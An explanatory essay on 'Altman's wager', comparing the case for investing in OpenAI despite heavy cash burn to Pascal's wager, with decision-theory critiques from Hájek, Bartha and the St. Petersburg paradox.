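# Altman's wager: Pascal's wager and the case for investing in OpenAI

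## Pascal's wager, expected value and OpenAI's need for capital

Altman's wager is the argument that investing in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is worthwhile even if the company will probably fail to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. An investor can lose only the sum invested, while the payoff from success is supposed to be immense, perhaps unlimited, so even a small chance of success justifies the investment. The name refers to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to Pascal's wager, a similar seventeenth-century argument about God. Critics think the AGI version repeats Pascal's mistake. Defenders answer that AGI is not improbable and that the calculation works with ordinary finite numbers.

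Both sides lean on a little decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

### Expected value, utility and the payoff matrix

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek's entry *Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin toss that costs $1 to play. Heads pays $3 and tails pays nothing, so the player ends up $2 ahead or $1 behind.

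| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Play | +2 | −1 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 |

This is a payoff matrix: the rows are choices, the columns are states of the world, and each cell shows what that combination yields. If the coin is fair, the expected value of playing is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½, or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so the player should play. Cut the prize to $2 and the expected value of playing drops to zero as well, at which point there is nothing to choose between the two rows. (Nobody actually walks away from a single toss with fifty cents. That is the average over a long run of tosses.)

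The same calculation shows how likely a win must be for a $1 ticket to be worth buying. The chance must be better than one in three for a $3 prize, one in a hundred for a $100 prize, and one in a million for a $1 million prize. A bigger prize makes up for worse odds, but for any finite prize, some probabilities are still too small to be worth the dollar.

The option with the highest expected value in dollars is not always the best choice, because utility, which is how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing, need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose someone can stake their entire wealth of $100 on a fair coin flip that returns either $250 or nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $125, which is more than $100. But suppose this person's utility is the square root of their wealth, a common way to model someone for whom each extra dollar matters a bit less than the last. Keeping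 the $100 is then worth 10 units of utility, while the gamble is worth half of about 15.8, or 7.9, so this person should keep the money. The standard rule in decision theory is therefore to pick the action with the highest expected utility. The simple version of the calculation assumes that the choice does not change the probabilities of the states, just as betting on heads does not make heads more likely.

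### Pascal's argument

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) was a French mathematician, physicist and theologian whose interest in gambling had led him to study probability. He wrote down the wager in notes for a book he never finished, and his editors published the notes after his death as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). The passage, headed "Infinite—nothing", fills two pieces of paper, with what the philosopher Ian Hacking described as "handwriting going in all directions". This is partly why scholars disagree about where one argument ends and the next begins. Hájek finds three main arguments for the same conclusion, interleaved in the text. The last is the one people usually call Pascal's wager.

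In all three, God either exists or does not, and a person can wager for or against God. Pascal holds that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but he insists that "you must wager. It is not optional." For him, someone who declines to decide and does not take up the religious life has wagered against God.

He begins with dominance. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," Pascal writes, which gives this matrix:

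| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Everything is won | Life as before |
| Wager against God | Misery | Life as before |

Wagering for God has a better result than wagering against if God exists, and an equally good one if not. The worst result of wagering for God (life as before) is also no worse than the best result of wagering against, a relation stronger than ordinary dominance that Hájek calls superdominance. The argument does not require weighing probabilities, and it does not depend on the size of the reward, since any improvement on misery would lead to the same conclusion.

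The argument depends on both cells in the right-hand column being the same. Pascal anticipates an objection to this and has an imagined opponent say, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires giving up at least some pleasures. Once the believer loses something in the state where God does not exist, neither row dominates, and the question becomes whether the possible reward justifies the loss.

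So Pascal turns to expected value, counted in lives and starting from even odds. Staking one life on an even chance of ending up with two has an expected gain of (1 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = 0, and Pascal says that a person "might still wager" on those terms. With three lives to win, the expected gain is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½, exactly as in the $3 coin bet, and he thinks refusing would be imprudent for someone who has to play anyway. The actual prize is "an eternity of life and happiness", so if three lives are enough to justify the wager, eternity certainly is. This version assumes that utility rises in proportion to the number of lives and that the probability of God's existence is one half, presumably because reason can decide nothing here, which leaves the question like a coin toss.

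The famous argument does without the even odds. All Pascal now asks for is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss", together with a finite stake and an infinite reward. In modern notation the matrix is:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. Call the probability that God exists p. The two expected utilities are then:

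- Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite

The top line relies on two rules for handling infinity. Multiplying it by any positive number leaves it infinite, and so does adding any finite number. Set p at one half, at one in a thousand or at one in a trillion, and the result is the same. Make f₁ as painful as you like, provided it stays finite, and the result is still the same. Every finite prize in the dollar bet had a probability below which the ticket was a waste of money. An infinite prize has no such floor, so any positive probability suffices. (Strictly, p must not be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.)

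Hájek sets out the argument with three premises: the payoff matrix is correct, rationality requires a person to give God's existence some positive probability, and rationality requires the action with the highest expected utility. Philosophers have disputed each premise, and some also dispute whether the conclusion follows. Still, Hacking called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", and people now use its method of reasoning outside theology.

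Pascal's argument is prudential, meaning that it concerns what it is wise to do, given what one stands to gain or lose. Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had offered proofs that God exists, but Pascal says that "we do not know if He is". The calculation gives no evidence that God exists, so a reader who accepts every step should still assign the same probability p to God's existence as at the start.

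Pascal also asks for more than a single act. His imagined unbeliever protests that he cannot just decide to believe, and Pascal accepts this. He tells him to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, and expects that the passions standing in the way of faith will weaken with time. On Hájek's reading, to wager for God is to start a way of life that continues until death, so the stake is large. But Pascal ends by promising that the convert will gain in this life too, by becoming humble, grateful and a sincere friend, among other things. If that were true, the convert would lose nothing by betting, and Hájek treats the passage as a possible fourth wager.

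The pattern extends easily to nonreligious subjects. Hájek gives the example of someone who argued for banning all recombinant DNA research if there was "even the smallest possibility" of it creating an unstoppable killer bacterium. The overwhelming term in that decision matrix is a loss, whereas investors in AGI stake money on an overwhelming gain.

### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research organisation co-chaired by Altman and Elon Musk. It has always said it aims to build AGI, and its mission, according to its charter, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Backers pledged $1 billion in donations, but only $133 million had arrived by 2021. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to take money from investors, whose returns were capped at a multiple of what they put in, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. OpenAI removed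 the cap in October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its legal form. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board and, at the time, a 26% stake.

OpenAI's revenue has since grown very fast, and its losses have grown too. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted operating loss, roughly the amount by which running costs exceeded revenue, rose from $10.1 billion the quarter before to $10.9 billion, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Including the shares that OpenAI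 gives its staff as pay, the quarter's operating loss was about $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027.

For an investor asked for more money, OpenAI's cash burn may matter more than its accounting loss. In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the burn at $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February had forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting. The company held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for a little over two years at the pace projected for 2026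 and 2027.

Most of the need comes from compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $138 billion from Amazon, the latter over eight years, and has contracted with Oracle for six gigawatts of data-centre capacity, as 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. Its plans go well beyond those contracts. In February 2026 the company gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things. The presentation also projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and a total cash shortfall of $278 billion over the five years. The shortfall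 can be so much smaller than the spending because partners pay much of the construction cost themselves. OpenAI would still have to cover the $278 billion from reserves, lenders or shareholders.

In early December 2026, OpenAI was asking shareholders for some of the capital it needed. It had closed on $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, but had originally wanted as much as $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). According to Faisal, it has since lowered the target to at most $20 billion, given investors longer to commit and postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. At its average 2026 spending rate, $11 billion lasts about three months.

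## How the wager on AGI is constructed

Anyone thinking of buying OpenAI shares in December 2026 is looking at a company that still spends far more than it earns. The wager is an argument for buying anyway. It has five premises:

1. There is some chance that AGI will arrive.
2. If it arrives, the payoff will be unlimited, or at least vast.
3. If it does not arrive, the investor's loss is finite.
4. Investing in OpenAI is a way to obtain the payoff.
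5. An investor should choose the option with the highest expected value.

The conclusion is that the investor should put money into OpenAI.

### The matrix

Call the stake c, and call V the profit if the bet succeeds, after the investor has recovered the stake.

| | AGI arrives | AGI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in OpenAI | V (infinite or very large) | −c |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

If the probability that AGI arrives is p, the expected value of investing is (p × V) − ((1 − p) × c), and the expected value of staying out is zero. If V is infinite, the same two rules for infinity that Pascal's argument relies on make investing the better choice for any p above zero, whether the stake is $100 or $100 billion. If V is merely very large, the decision depends on p, as it did for the $1 ticket. A stake that would return 100 times its size is worth risking only if the chance of success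 is above 1%.

An investor who thinks the payoff is unlimited doesn't need to estimate how likely AGI is, while one who thinks the payoff is vast but finite has to estimate both the payoff and the odds. Neither version of the wager can be justified by dominance, the relation Pascal began with, because an investor who buys and sees no AGI is worse off by c than one who kept the money.

The premise that OpenAI is a way to obtain the payoff covers several steps. The left-hand column only says that AGI arrives. For the investor to collect V, OpenAI also has to be the company that builds it, or at least one of those that profit from it, and the profit has to reach the shareholders. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, OpenAI has a one-in-five chance of capturing the gains if it does, and shareholders then have an even chance of being paid. The probability that belongs in the calculation is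 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. With an infinite V this changes nothing, since 5% of infinity is still infinite. With a finite V it cuts the expected payoff to a tenth of what the 50% figure suggested. (Pascal's matrix has a similar step built in, because it assumes that if God exists, he rewards the people who wager for him.)

The table also has no column for an OpenAI that never builds AGI but does well selling software. That outcome is plausible for a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, and the investor might then lose only part of the stake, or make money. In *AGI or Bust*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler says he thinks OpenAI has more or less ruled out this middle outcome, because it has raised and promised so much money that AI "simply working at a smaller scale" will no longer be enough. Two columns are a fair simplification if he is right, but otherwise the table makes the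 investment look like more of a gamble than it is.

The zeros in the bottom row are simplifications too. Money kept out of OpenAI can earn a return elsewhere, and if AGI is built, a person who owns no shares might still gain or suffer from it. The investor also has more options than Pascal's unbeliever, who has to bet his whole life one way or the other. An investor can put in 1% of a portfolio, or wait a year.

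### Who has made the argument

The fullest sympathetic version is *Infinity Missions*, an essay Packy McCormick published in his technology newsletter, Not Boring, in October 2024. McCormick argues that some projects get almost unlimited money because people stop doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis once the stakes seem infinite. Spending on this scale has usually come from governments trying to avoid disaster. The Manhattan Project took roughly 1% of the US government's budget, and NASA's share peaked at 4.4% in 1966, during the race to the Moon. McCormick thinks private companies now spend this way in pursuit of a gain, and that the race to build AGI "mirrors Pascal's Wager so closely it almost feels too on the nose".

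His matrix differs from the one above only in giving those who do not invest a practically infinite loss if AGI arrives, because he has in mind companies afraid of losing a race. Believing in AGI and investing has "practically infinite upside", and a finite cost if AGI turns out to be impossible. He concludes that companies have a reason to pursue such missions "no matter how small their probability of success or how much it costs", which is the wager in its unlimited form.

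McCormick also writes, "I am using infinity loosely here, but you get the point." If "infinity" just means "a great deal of money", he has to drop the clause about how small the probability can be.

The payoffs in his main piece of evidence are finite. He quotes Gavin Baker, a technology investor, who was explaining on the podcast Invest Like the Best why the heads of Meta, Microsoft and Google seemed so unconcerned about the return on their AI spending (the Colossus transcript has a section headed "Creating Digital God"). Baker said the people in control believe they are in a race to create a "Digital God", and that whoever gets there first will have something worth "tens of trillions or hundreds of trillions". He was reporting what he thought other people believed, and he left open whether the belief was ridiculous. "God" here means a superintelligence far beyond human ability, which is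 much more than AGI.

McCormick thinks that infinite stakes attract money that no calculation with finite numbers could justify, but a calculation with Baker's finite numbers might justify it. By McCormick's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $196 billion on research and infrastructure in 2023. If all of it were a single bet on a $10 trillion prize, the bottom of Baker's range, the bet would break even at a probability of about 2%. For a $100 trillion prize, it would break even at about 0.2%. This estimate is crude, since much of the money went on other things and the race has cost far more since then, but it shows that someone who accepts Baker's valuation doesn't need to assume an infinite payoff to justify spending on this scale.

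McCormick approves of the wager because, he writes, even when capital markets are wrong, "humanity tends to benefit from their overinvestment". This could be true even if every shareholder lost money.

Brian Wang, a technology blogger, also made the comparison in March 2025, laying out the wager in four cases. People at OpenAI seem to have used something like it in conversation. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith describes raising worries about costs and competition with current or former OpenAI staff, who answered that none of it mattered because OpenAI would be the first to reach AGI. Smith calls this Pascal's wager and rejects it as a business model. By his account, though, the staff expected OpenAI to win and were not arguing from long odds.

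### What Altman has said

Altman's name is on the argument mainly because of two remarks, and neither of them contains all of it.

Altman made the first in the spring of 2019, at an event held by StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter. The journalist Connie Loizos asked how OpenAI was going to make money. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) recounts from the recording that Altman said OpenAI had never made any revenue, had no plans to, and had no idea how it might. He said it had given investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman told them that was all right, but it was "what I actually believe is gonna happen".

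He does seem to have meant it. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) had announced its new for-profit arm and written, about how to produce a return, that "we hope to figure that out only once we've created safe AGI". It also capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The company expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them and its staff, but that surplus was to go to the non-profit. Investors also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's charter took priority over their returns, even if they lost their entire stake. So when Altman made the remark, V was at most 99 times c for those investors, not infinite. An investor who expected to reach the cap whenever OpenAI succeeded would have needed a better than 1% chance of success to come out ahead on average.

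Altman's 2019 remark relies on the premise that AGI would pay OpenAI's investors. He did not say how likely OpenAI was to build AGI, nor did he argue that people should invest because of a small chance of success. The remark was soon out of date. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, a fairly ordinary revenue plan.

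The religious language came later, and from people other than Altman. Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, quoted Altman's remark in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) as an explanation of OpenAI's revenue model. *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (Levine, 2025) described the plan as building an artificial superintelligence, asking it how to make money, and following its advice. Levine jokingly summed this up as "We will create God and then ask it for money." But Altman had spoken of a "generally intelligent system", and a machine could fit that description without being anything like a god.

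Altman made the other remark during a talk at Stanford in spring 2024. The interviewer, Ravi Belani, said that OpenAI had burned $520 million the year before and asked whether this worried him. Altman answered that he did not care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, reported that Altman "believes any cost is justified", under a headline that described some breakthroughs as "priceless", which would make their payoff close to infinite.

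In the full transcript, published in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), Altman attached two conditions. OpenAI had to be on course to create "way more value for society than that", and it had to find a way to pay its bills. Hetzner's quotation omits the condition about value. With both conditions included, Altman was saying that a large cost is fine if the benefit is much larger, which is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning with finite amounts. He was also describing a benefit to society, and he did not say how much of it would go to shareholders. His top figure no longer sounds like an exaggeration, given that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026.

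Elsewhere in the same talk, Altman said he could imagine building "PhD level intelligence in any area" and then seeing no change in world economic growth for years. He found this strange and said it had not been his original intuition. He also declined to predict when AGI would arrive, partly because he thought the usual definitions were too loose. If PhD-level AI can leave economic growth unchanged, the second premise needs much more support than the arrival of AGI.

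Some of Altman's other statements point to a bigger payoff, though not obviously one for investors. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that if AGI "really truly fully happens", he could imagine ways in which it "breaks capitalism". That might make everyone rich, but it might also make shares worthless. When Brad Gerstner, a podcaster who had invested in OpenAI, asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion, Altman offered to find him a buyer for his shares rather than beginning with AGI, according to Futurism's *Do You Know Who I Am?*. His offer was a claim about demand for the stock, and it would hold for as long as that demand lasted, whether or not AGI ever arrived.

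OpenAI has also moved away from the scenario in which its payoff would be greatest. In May 2025, in a statement quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the company said that capping returns had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did now that there were many. This is slightly odd for an investor, because OpenAI was removing the contractual limit on V just as it said the largest values of V had become less likely. Altman now seems to oppose that scenario outright. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. Later that month he gave an interview to Cheeky Pint (2026), published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

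On this evidence, Altman believes that AGI is achievable and would be worth far more than it costs, and in 2019 he believed that it would find a way to repay OpenAI's investors. He does not argue in these remarks that the payoff is infinite or that a tiny chance of it would be reason enough to invest, which are the two claims that make the argument Pascal's.

The phrase "Altman's wager" has no traceable author. It is a label for an argument that writers usually call Pascal's wager, as McCormick and Smith do. The older name causes some confusion, because writers on AI also use it for the argument that people should work to prevent an AI catastrophe even if one is very unlikely. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this second argument, which concerns spending money to avoid a huge loss. A person could accept that argument and still decline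 to invest in OpenAI.

### Four bettors

The premises refer to "the investor", but at least four parties have a stake in AGI, and the payoffs in the matrix are different for each of them.

OpenAI's management decides how much to spend and how fast, but most of the money belongs to other people. Making money may not be management's main goal. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said his personal motive was that building AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most "exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do". Someone with that goal could reasonably accept odds that a pension fund should refuse.

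Management's choice also affects the probabilities. The simple calculation assumes that betting does not make the outcome more likely, but OpenAI buys computing power because it expects this to bring AGI closer. For management, the value of extra spending therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If another $50 billion raises that chance from 30% to 31%, management would multiply V by 1%, because the other 30% does not depend on the extra spending.

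The original matrix fits an outside investor best. A shareholder can lose only the stake, and someone who buys existing shares from an employee has practically no influence on whether AGI arrives, since the money goes to the seller. The prize is a share of whatever OpenAI becomes worth. Under the structure in force since October 2025, all stockholders share "proportionally in any increase in value", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so a fixed multiple no longer limits V. But the prize still depends on how much of AGI's value OpenAI keeps. If AGI cures diseases but competition drives its price down to the cost of electricity, shareholders may not gain much even though the world benefits enormously.

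A large technology company such as Microsoft or Google bets on AGI by buying chips and building data centres, as well as by holding shares. *The biggest bet in history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the biggest buyers' hardware at around $2.5 trillion and its loss of value at about a quarter each year. Some of this investment could still earn money without AGI, because other customers rent computing power. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the investor David Cahn calls the idea that stockpiled computing power would be valuable regardless "tenuous at best", because the chips lose value so quickly.

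These companies also have existing businesses to protect, so the bottom-left cell of their matrix may hold a large loss where the outside investor's holds a zero. Baker recounted second-hand that Google's co-founder, Larry Page, had apparently said inside the company that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. A reader of McCormick's essay pointed out that if Google would spend itself into bankruptcy, it also faces ruin if AGI never comes, and the top-right cell is no longer the small, tolerable loss that the wager requires.

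Society also has a stake in the wager, though most of its members never chose to take part. It can gain even when investors lose. McCormick's example is an internet provider in Colombia that offered very fast connections for $80 a month by borrowing networking designs from data centres and using cheap laser parts that the AI build-out had made possible. But society also shares in losses that do not appear in any investor's payoff matrix. Siegler describes how a setback at OpenAI could hurt Nvidia, which supplies most of its chips, then the wider stock market, and then jobs and pensions, including those of people who never bought a share.

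The worst outcome for society may lie in the column that investors count as a win. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits Altman's line that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be great companies in the meantime. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports a milder case he made in October 2026, that the world should tolerate some misuse, scams and hacking because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. This is again a comparison of finite amounts, but now he is making it on everyone's behalf.

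The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) objects to this. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back seat, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, though the driver asks the passengers first and they say no.

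## What goes wrong when a payoff is infinite

A passenger in Häggström's taxi can weigh the time saved against the risk because both are finite. In the unlimited version of the wager on AGI, the gain is infinite and this weighing stops working, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. The same rule makes Pascal's argument so powerful.

Take two AI companies. One has a 50% chance of building AGI and passing the gains on to its shareholders. The other consists of two people with a rented server, and its chance is one in a billion. If the payoff is infinite and the stake is c, the expected values are:

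- Good company: (0.5 × ∞) − (0.5 × c) = ∞
- Hopeless company: (0.000000001 × ∞) − (0.999999999 × c) = ∞

An investor who goes by expected value has no reason to prefer the good company. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey noticed the same thing about heaven. Anyone sensible would much rather have a 99% chance of getting there than a 1% chance, but both have infinite expected utility. (If some outcome also carried an infinite loss, the sum could come to ∞ − ∞, which has no value at all.)

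An infinite payoff also makes the size of an investment irrelevant to its expected value. Suppose that $1 buys a billionth of the payoff that $1 billion buys. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so the two investments have the same expected value. Investors still need to estimate the odds to decide which company to back and how much to invest, even though the wager was supposed to spare them that work.

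### Hájek's coin toss

If Hájek (2003) is right, the argument doesn't even show that investing beats not investing. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, he grants Pascal every premise and imagines someone who tosses a fair coin, then wagers for God on heads and against God on tails. The expected utility is half of infinity plus half of some finite amount, which is infinity, so tossing the coin is exactly as good as wagering for God outright.

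A mixed strategy lets a chance device decide between choices, and the odds can be as unfavourable as you like. Hájek's examples include wagering for God only if a die lands on six, only if a lottery ticket wins next week, or only if a meteor passes through a mountain by a quantum fluke. All of these have the same infinite expected value as wagering outright.

Even without a device, someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some small chance of wagering for God one day, and Hájek thinks the same is true of someone who worships the devil. A small chance of an infinite reward is worth as much as a large chance of it, so every action open to a rational person has the same infinite expected utility. If that were right, there would be no point in reasoning about what to do. Hájek concludes that decision theory can't use infinite utilities of this simple kind, and that Pascal's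 argument is invalid, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

The wager on AGI has the same flaw. With an infinite payoff, tossing a coin and buying OpenAI shares only on heads has the same expected value as putting in $1 billion today. So does leaving the money in a savings account, since the investor might change her mind next year, or selling every share she owns, since she might buy them back.

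*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, by the philosopher Bradley Monton, defends Pascal. Someone whose coin lands tails faces the same choice as before, so by the same reasoning should toss again, and with repeated tosses the coin is practically certain to land heads eventually. This holds only if the chance of acting doesn't shrink too fast. A person who tosses one coin this year, two next year, three the year after and so on, and acts only if all of that year's coins land heads, has about a 29% chance of never acting. Even if Monton is right, his argument shows only that an investor should buy something at some point, not what or how much to buy, because one dollar in the hopeless company still has the same infinite expected payoff as $1 billion in the good one.

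George Schlesinger, another defender of Pascal, proposed breaking ties between options with infinite expected value by choosing the one most likely to win the prize. This deals with the coin toss and ranks the good company above the hopeless one. Hájek finds the principle plausible but points out that Pascal's argument doesn't contain it.

The tie-breaker has strange results for investors. Buying more shares does not make an outside investor more likely to hold some when AGI arrives, so investing $1 and investing $1 billion are still tied. To maximise the chance of owning part of the winner, an investor would put a dollar into every AI company that will take it. This is cheap and harmless, but it would not raise enough money to build a data centre.

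### Bartha's repair and what it costs

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem, which Bartha (2007) explains in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One condition is that a person choosing between two gambles with the same pair of prizes prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. Infinite utility violates this condition, as the example of the two AI companies shows. The wager also has choosing by expected value as a premise, and an investor who assumes an infinite payoff loses the standard reason for accepting it.

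Bartha's solution is to value the prize only by comparison with other outcomes, instead of giving it a number of its own. Each comparison, which he calls a relative utility, involves three outcomes. For an investor, they might be the AGI payoff, keeping her savings, and losing her savings. If she would be indifferent between keeping her savings and risking them for a 10% chance of the AGI payoff, the payoff is worth 10 times as much to her as the savings, measured from the point of losing them. If she would be indifferent at 1%, it is worth 100 times as much. If she would take the gamble at any chance, however small, the payoff's relative utility is infinite. The definition uses only her preferences, so it doesn't require multiplying infinity by anything.

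The next step is to measure every outcome against the best one. Applied to AGI, Bartha's method gives this matrix:

| | AGI arrives | AGI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 1 | 0 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of collecting the payoff is p, investing scores p and not investing scores 0. Tossing a coin to decide whether to invest scores p/2, so it no longer ties with investing. The good company scores 0.5, and the hopeless one scores a billionth. Bartha proves that choosing the highest score works much like ordinary expected utility and is compatible with all but one of the standard conditions on preferences.

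He gives up the continuity condition, which holds that if one outcome lies between a better one and a worse one, then some gamble on the better and the worse is exactly as good as having the middle one for certain. The investor with infinite relative utility violates this condition because she would bet her savings however long the odds.

The method also loses information about finite amounts. In the matrix, keeping the savings and losing them both score zero, because both are negligible compared with the infinite payoff. Bartha points out that a second matrix, measured against an ordinary outcome, can rank the finite results properly. But that matrix contains an infinite value again, so the coin toss ties with investing, as it did before.

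The most serious problem with the repair, at least for an argument about money, is that it assumes what the wager was meant to establish. Bartha acknowledges that Pascal's argument would have "no grip whatsoever" on someone who doesn't already prefer any chance of salvation to any worldly good. A devout person might feel that way about heaven, but an investor would have to feel that way about profits, and be ready to give up her house and pension for a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting them. On Bartha's account, calling the payoff infinite describes the investor's attitude and gives her no information about AGI.

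The repair doesn't produce a sensible stake either. Bartha suggests, as an optional principle, that two prizes should count as equally good if both are infinitely good compared with an ordinary life. Under this principle, the payoff on $1 is as good as the payoff on $1 billion, so the two stakes tie again. Without it, the investor can say that a larger share is better, but then any increase in her share outweighs any finite cost, and she should stake everything she owns and borrow more.

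Another repair Hájek considered uses surreal numbers, a system invented by the mathematician John Conway in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. This ranks the options correctly, but Hájek rejects it because there is always a bigger surreal number, so salvation would no longer be the best possible thing. That objection doesn't apply to an investor, because AGI profits don't have to be the best possible thing. But she would still have to stake everything, because even a tiny fraction of an infinite surreal number exceeds every finite cost.

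### The St. Petersburg game

An expected value can be infinite even when every possible prize is finite, and shares are closer to this case than to one with an infinite prize.

The standard example is a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in the early eighteenth century and Daniel Bernoulli discussed in a 1738 paper for the academy in St. Petersburg. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads, and it doubles with each further toss.

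| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |

Each row adds $1 to the expected value and there is no last row, so the total is infinite. Someone who cares only about expected money should pay any price to play. But a player who pays $1,000 has only a one in 512 chance of getting it back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with Ian Hacking that few people would pay even $25. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, asked people to bid for a version with real money. Bids were typically less than twice the smallest prize, or less than $4 here.

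One explanation is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley took this view in *The Petersburg Paradox* (1972), arguing that no rational person would believe in the promised payoff. If the casino can pay at most about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth $41. If it can pay a thousand times as much, the game is worth $51. Practically all of the infinite value comes from prizes larger than any casino could pay. Shareholders in a company that builds AGI would likewise have to be paid out of what the economy produces, which might be far more than it produces today but would be finite in any given year.

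Daniel Bernoulli's explanation was that utility rises more slowly than money. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, so that every doubling adds the same amount of utility, the game is worth only $4. But *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) notes that a game whose prizes grow much faster would have infinite expected utility even with logarithmic utility. As long as utility has no upper limit, someone can design such a game.

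### Durand's growth stocks

In 1957 the economist David Durand pointed out that investors were already playing a version of the St. Petersburg game. *St Petersburg Paradox* (Chew, 2022) reprints much of Durand's article, "Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox". Durand imagines that Peter, who runs the coin game, sets up a company in a growth industry and offers shares to Paul, the player.

A common way to value a share is to add up all its future dividends, after reducing each one because money received later is worth less than money received now. If the discount rate is r, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1 + r) today. Let D be next year's dividend, and suppose dividends grow at rate g for ever. Then:

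Value = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is lower than r, the terms shrink and the sum is D/(r − g). If g equals r, every year adds the same amount, just as every toss in the coin game adds $1, and the total is infinite. If g is higher than r, the terms grow and the total is also infinite. The formula therefore works only when r exceeds g, an assumption the St. Louis Fed (2021) states in its derivation.

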